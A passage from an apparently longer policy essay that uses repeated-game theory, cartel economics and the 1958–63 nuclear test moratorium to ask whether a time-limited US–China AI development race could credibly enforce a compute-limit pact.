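A symmetric race fails this test. In the quarterly example, where the alarm catches 60% of cheats and goes off falsely 10% of the time, the pact is worth 15.7 to each side during restraint and 13.5 on the first day of a three-quarter race. Each government would gain 2.24 if both skipped the race, 1.53 if both stopped it after one quarter, and 0.79 if both stopped it after two.

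By Green and Porter's logic, skipping the punishment is easy to justify as well as profitable, because after an alarm each government can tell the other in good faith that probably neither has cheated. A guilty government would propose skipping it in the same words as an innocent one, so the proposal is not evidence of guilt or innocence.

A shorter race does less harm to the sides carrying it out, but packing the same harm into less time doesn't make the race less tempting to skip. If a punishment is just severe enough to deter cheating, each side loses 2.1 however long it lasts, and both sides avoid that entire loss by skipping it.

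| Punishment | Gain to each side from skipping it | Value of having the pact at all | Risk of wrecking the pact that makes a skip not worth it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harsh quarter | 2.1 | 16.0 | 13% |
| Three quarters of ordinary racing | 2.2 | 15.7 | 14% |
| Twelve quarters of ordinary racing | 4.9 | 10.7 | 46% |
| Permanent racing | 6.9 | 6.9 | 100% |

The last column accounts for precedent, meaning the chance that skipping a punishment convinces both governments they will never carry out the threat, so that the pact collapses and they race forever. If the punishment is a three-quarter race, skipping it is a mistake when that chance is above 14%. If the punishment is a permanent race, skipping it is always worth trying, because the worst outcome is the permanent race they would have had anyway. A bounded race therefore resists renegotiation better than a grim trigger.

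The one harsh quarter gives diplomats only three months to arrange a reprieve, while a three-quarter race gives them nine, a practical advantage that the table leaves out. But its harm comes all at once, and a government facing a terrible quarter will probably try harder to avoid it than it would to avoid three mediocre ones.

A weak alarm makes these problems worse. If it caught only 30% of cheats, each side would have to lose about 5.3 in any punishment that deterred cheating, so skipping the punishment would be two and a half times as tempting.

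Deterrence can still work if some races are skipped, but the others have to last longer. If both sides expected to call off half of all races, each race would have to last six quarters instead of three. People failed to carry out their threats about that often in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment. If both sides expected to call off 80%, each race would have to last 21 quarters, and above about 87% no race would be long enough to deter either side.

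### Is the test too strict?

Farrell and Maskin's condition rules out every symmetric race, so it matters whether the condition is right. They think the weak version is too weak in one respect, because two players could meet it and still see another agreement that both prefer. Their strong version therefore also requires that no part of the agreement be worse for both sides than some other weakly renegotiation-proof agreement. Agreements that meet the strong version don't always exist. Bernheim and Ray address this by letting players dismiss an alternative that they would later abandon too. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they find that only cyclical behaviour meets their condition for some payoffs and intermediate discount factors.

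The economist David Pearce instead allows an agreement to include a phase that is bad for both sides, unless some other self-enforcing agreement is better than that phase even at its own worst moment. *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, by Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, builds on the idea of equal bargaining power. In their account, a player can credibly object to a harsh phase only if another self-enforcing agreement never leaves anyone so badly off.

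On this view, "let's forget it this once" is a weak objection. If the sides always skipped the punishment, the agreement would not deter cheating and would collapse into a race worth 0. In the quarterly example, the mildest symmetric punishment that protects full restraint leaves each side with 13.9 at its lowest point. The three-quarter race leaves each with 13.5, so a government could fairly ask to trim it slightly, but not to cancel it.

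Which view fits Washington and Beijing depends on whether their leaders think of skipping a punishment as a single decision or as a rule for the future. Leaders who expect to leave office before the next alarm have good reason to think of it as a single decision.

The rules can also make a skip risky for whoever accepts it. In work by Geir Asheim that Farrell and Maskin summarise, a player can pretend to agree to call off the punishment, cheat while the other cooperates, and then insist on going back to the original rules, under which neither of them was behaving as required. The other player foresees this and refuses the skip. A treaty that required a race after an alarm would create a similar danger, because a government could promise not to race, race anyway, and say that it was only obeying the treaty. In the quarterly example, the danger is too small to help much. A would lose 1 for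 the quarter if B raced after all and gain 2.24 if B kept its word, so A would refuse the skip only if it thought B was more than about 69% likely to race.

A treaty could also penalise a government for asking to skip a punishment. In *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, players make and answer proposals under a fixed procedure. A proposal to skip a punishment fails if making it leads to an outcome that is worse for the proposer and better for whoever refuses. In an AI pact, a government that asked to skip a punishment might first have to open another site to inspectors.

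A cleaner solution is a punishment that harms only the violator, who holds back while the injured side races. The injured side then has no wish to cancel the punishment, but this approach requires evidence that identifies the violator.

### What a meeting should cost

McCutcheon (1997), in *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?*, argues that a modest penalty for meeting to discuss prices may help cartels by making the threat of a price war credible. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids such meetings, and economists had generally assumed that this hindered cartels. Firms have to meet once to set up a cartel, and they would have to meet again to call off a price war. The first meeting is worth more to them than the second. If the expected fine lies between the two amounts, they risk the first meeting and avoid the second, so they carry out the price war.

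The table above gives the equivalent range for an AI pact. If the threat is a three-quarter race, talks that cost each government more than 2.24 and less than 15.7 would let the two sides sign the pact but keep them from cancelling the punishment. If the threat is a permanent race, no cost of talks can do both, because reviving the pact is worth exactly as much as signing it. McCutcheon's remedy therefore needs a punishment that ends.

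The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, which makes it much easier for them to talk. By McCutcheon's reasoning, that weakens any threat to race, because the other side would know that a president could get the race cancelled with one telephone call.

However, the evidence suggests that communication helps sustain cooperation. In an experiment reported in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014), players could sustain cooperation if they shared an understanding that they would punish cheating. The most effective messages were credible threats, made beforehand, to punish a cheat. Being able to renegotiate also helped cooperation, contrary to some theoretical predictions. The sugar refiners' weekly meetings also let them adapt their agreement to new circumstances, and Genesove and Mullin consider it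 a defect of the formal theory that it gives talk no such role. No cartel can foresee everything, and foresight is even harder for a pact on a technology that changes every few months.

These findings come from students and sugar refiners, whose decisions to call off a punishment rarely affected national security. Still, they suggest that rivals can use a communication channel to cancel a punishment for two reasons, and that only one of them is harmful. If a quick check shows that a faulty power meter set off the alarm, cancelling the race lowers the false-alarm rate. By the earlier calculation, halving that rate helps a pact more than catching every cheat would. But cancelling a race because both sides would rather not have it lowers the expected punishment for everyone, including cheats.

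Two governments that want to avoid a race will claim that the alarm was faulty even if it wasn't. So the inspection body, not the two leaders, should decide whether an alarm was faulty, and it should work to a deadline and publish its reasons. The channel could carry evidence and warnings freely. Cancelling a race for any other reason could require something slow and public, such as an amendment to the treaty. The American president would then probably need the votes of two thirds of the Senate. That would make cancelling harder, though it is unclear whether by the right amount.

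Even this may not bind two governments that both want to stop racing, because they can stop regardless of what the treaty requires. Nobody else could force them to race, and every other country would be relieved to see them stop.

### Agreeing that the race is over

If the two sides do race, then to stop together they need to agree on the day, the limit they will return to, and how each will know the other has stopped.

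The day the punishment ends is the easiest to settle, because the treaty can set it in advance as a number of days after the public alarm. It cannot depend on either side's judgement that the other has suffered enough.

The old limit is the natural one to return to, because basing new limits on the race's results would reward whoever raced hardest, as the bromine producers' rule did. But algorithms will have improved during the race, so the same ceiling on computing power would allow more capable models than before. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of algorithmic progress, restoring the old level of capability after nine months would mean cutting the ceiling to about 44% of what it was. If the treaty does not specify whether "the old limit" means the old ceiling or the old capability, the two governments will have to negotiate its meaning while racing.

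That negotiation could last a long time. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that governments that care more about the future are easier to hold to an agreement, but also bargain harder over its terms because the terms will matter to them for longer. In the quarterly example, suppose one side could win terms worth an extra 0.1 per quarter by refusing to stop until the other gave in. With δ = 0.95, those terms are worth 2 in total, enough to justify racing for nearly two more quarters. With δ = 0.99, they are worth 10, enough to justify racing for about nine more. Fixing the limits in advance removes the reason to hold out, at least in theory.

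The hardest part is proving that training has stopped. On the last day of the race, each government must decide whether to shut down its training runs without knowing whether the other will. If both stop, the pact resumes. If only A stops, A gets −1 for the quarter and another three-quarter race begins. Under the earlier payoffs, A should stop only if it thinks B is at least 52% likely to stop. Friendly governments could easily have that much trust, but it may be harder for these two after nine months of racing because one was under suspicion.

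If the two sides ended the punishment in four equal steps, with inspectors confirming each step before the next, neither would risk more than a quarter as much at any time as it would by stopping all at once. Each would need only about 13% confidence in the other to take the first step, and by the second it would have some evidence that the other was stopping too.

Inspectors would also find it harder to tell restraint from cheating in the first quarter after a race, because half-finished training runs, newly connected chips and staff still moving back to other work all look like cheating. In the quarterly example, an alarm has to be at least 47 percentage points more likely after cheating than after compliance. With alarm rates of 60% and 10%, the difference is 50 points, only 3 above the minimum. If activity left over from the race raised the false-alarm rate to 20% while the detection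 rate stayed at 60%, the difference would fall to 40 points, and either side would gain from racing one quarter longer than agreed. The pact would therefore need its best inspections in the quarter right after a race, or a longer punishment.

A government may not accept inspections that thorough, because they would show the other side what the government had built during the race. It would have the most reason to hide this if it had done well.

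Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, study how conflict can persist between rivals who are unsure of each other's preferences, see each other's actions imperfectly and misjudge each other's beliefs. They extend the security dilemma, in which each side arms mainly from fear of the other, to repeated play, where the rivals gradually learn what the other is like, and show that this can produce spirals, traps and cycles of conflict. A bounded race that ended as planned would be a cycle, but it would become a trap if each side kept racing because the other was racing, since neither would then learn that the other had been willing to stop.

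The dispute over how to end a race is one example of a gap that a critic found in the AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China deal. The plan covers in detail how each country could see and destroy the other's computing power, but has very little on how they would settle a disagreement short of that. In the group's scenario, when a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators want to ban, the president telephones Xi and they bargain and threaten until Xi gives way. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A co-author of the plan replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that openness about research, plus the threat to destroy computing power, would still improve on the present even if governments had to muddle through each case. That may be true of decisions about banning a training method, but it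 is harder to accept for ending a race, because the countries would keep racing until they reached an agreement.

### The nuclear test moratorium

Between 1958 and 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, resumed with an enormous burst of tests, and then permanently stopped most kinds of test. This is the closest case to a bounded race between rival powers.

The pause grew out of separate announcements more than a negotiated text. The Soviet Union said in March 1958 that it would suspend its tests. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva, and Britain joined in. The Soviet Union then tested twice in the first days of November. Eisenhower declared that this released the United States from its offer, but he kept to the suspension anyway. Forgiving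 this first breach seems to have done him no harm, and the moratorium held for almost three years.

In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson distinguish three ways for a state to slow an arms race: acting alone, bargaining tacitly through actions, and negotiating. The nuclear test moratorium combined all three, which made its terms vague. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The Soviet government had said it would not resume unless the Western powers did.

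At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so on 1 September. Whether this was a breach is debatable. No treaty forbade it, and the United States had already declared itself free to test. But the Soviet Union did break its own pledge, since neither the United States nor Britain had tested first. It pointed to the tests that France, a Western ally outside the moratorium, had carried out since February 1960. A similar argument could arise in an AI pact if a third country or a company in an allied state exceeded the limit.

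The Soviet Union had also prepared the tests in secret while its diplomats were negotiating in Geneva, so the first test came two days after the announcement. The United States was much less ready. It tested underground two weeks later, but did not begin a large atmospheric series until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet one began. A government that stays ready to race while its rival does not has an advantage, so a treaty that uses a race as punishment would have to specify what preparations each side may make.

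Nobody set a limit on the burst of testing. Each country ended a series when it had run the tests it had planned, and began another when it had more to test. The Soviet Union carried out about 140 tests in 1961 and 1962, compared with about 83 in its whole programme before the pause. One of the 1961 tests, in October, was the largest man-made explosion ever. The nuclear powers together ran more tests in 1962 than in any other year.

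In March 1962 President Kennedy announced that American atmospheric nuclear tests would begin in late April, but offered to skip them if the Soviet Union signed a test-ban treaty first. It didn't, and the tests went ahead. The Soviet Union had just finished a large series of its own, so signing would have meant giving up the chance to answer the American tests in exchange for an agreement with inspections, which it had been refusing for years.

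A change in the limit ended the burst. The two sides had never agreed on how many inspections a year each could demand to check for secret underground tests. Washington had come down to seven, and Moscow offered no more than three. In the summer of 1963 they dropped the question. The treaty they signed with Britain that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but still allowed underground tests. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and public anger about fallout gave both leaders reasons to want the treaty.

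The two powers returned to restraint about two years after the moratorium broke, but to a looser form that they could verify without trusting each other. Testing continued underground for almost three more decades. An AI pact might recover in the same way, by giving up the limits that nobody can check and keeping those that can be checked with satellites and chip registers. But one case, with no agreed punishment and a brush with nuclear war along the way, is weak evidence for a race designed to end on schedule. It does show that rivals can return to restraint after a burst of testing, and that the return can take years if they haven't agreed on a date and a limit beforehand.

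### How deep an agreement a finite threat can hold

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) model a treaty enforced by punishments of fixed length. Without the treaty, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff. The treaty cuts both tariffs by the same amount. If one country breaks it, even slightly, the other suspends the treaty for a set number of periods. The discount factor is 0.95, as in the quarterly example.

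As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5% cut needs a punishment of two periods, and even an endless punishment can support a cut of at most 37.19%. The violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, but Downs and colleagues note that the loss need not match the harm to the other side or anyone's sense of fairness.

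In the quarterly AI example, too, a stronger temptation to cheat requires a longer race. With a 60% chance of an alarm when someone cheats and a 10% chance of a false alarm, a temptation of *k* = 0.5 requires a race of two quarters, *k* = 1 requires three, *k* = 2 requires nine, and *k* = 3 requires 31. Above about *k* = 3.3, no race is long enough. A stricter ceiling on AI development presumably makes cheating more tempting, so short races can enforce only a fairly mild ceiling.

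Downs and colleagues used their model to challenge what they call the managerial school. Its members had found that states comply with most of their regulatory treaties although violations are rarely punished, and had concluded that punishment is irrelevant. The school's members blame most breaches on vague wording, lack of capacity or unforeseen events. Abram and Antonia Chayes, two of its leading figures, warn that retaliation may do more harm than the violation by setting off a long series of counter-retaliations. This is the danger of unsynchronised races described earlier.

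Downs and colleagues reply that states choose treaties they would mostly have kept anyway. They compare this to a school board that cuts orchestra rehearsals, finds that the orchestras make no more mistakes than before, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The board has missed that the orchestras switched to easier music. The interim agreement of the first US–Soviet arms talks froze missile launchers at about their existing numbers, and its successor allowed each side's nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The deep cuts came later, as the Soviet system was collapsing, so it is hard to tell how much the treaties required beyond what the two sides would have done without them. If an AI pact set its ceiling near what the companies already planned, both sides would comply, and their compliance would not show whether the threat of a race worked.

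Demanding treaties had more trouble. Members often broke the Washington Naval Treaty, an unusually ambitious agreement that limited the great powers' warships in the 1920s. One Japanese cruiser, for example, exceeded its announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers were about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept them from responding to the ones they knew about. A government can skip a punishment without negotiating with anyone.

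World trade rules show one way to make punishment more likely. Under the old system, a country accused of breaking the rules could block the ruling against it, and members authorised retaliation only once. Under the World Trade Organization, created in the mid-1990s, retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the deeper tariff cuts of that period without this change. An AI pact could copy the rule to prevent an accused government from vetoing a punishment race, but if the pact had only two members, they could still skip the race by both objecting.

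In their 1995 book *Optimal Imperfection?*, Downs and Rocke conclude more broadly that the best enforcement is often deliberately imperfect. Governments can't foresee what domestic pressure they will face. If the penalty for breaking a trade agreement is too mild, they break it whenever it is convenient. If it is too harsh, they refuse to sign, or they leave when an election or a struggling industry makes compliance impossible. They do better with a penalty that a government under exceptional pressure will accept before returning to the agreement.

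This reasoning fits small overruns of a training limit well. A government that had to let a laboratory finish a run, after a power failure or a court ruling, could compensate its rival with a matching allowance, much as the sugar refiners matched one another's concessions. The reasoning fits a bid for a decisive lead badly, because a government that expects to win will not compensate its rival and return to the pact. The pact would need a different punishment for such a bid, one that both governments would be unwilling to skip even though both would suffer. Neither McCutcheon's costly meetings nor a fixed end date makes that easy, because a larger temptation to cheat requires a larger punishment, and both sides gain more by calling off a larger punishment.
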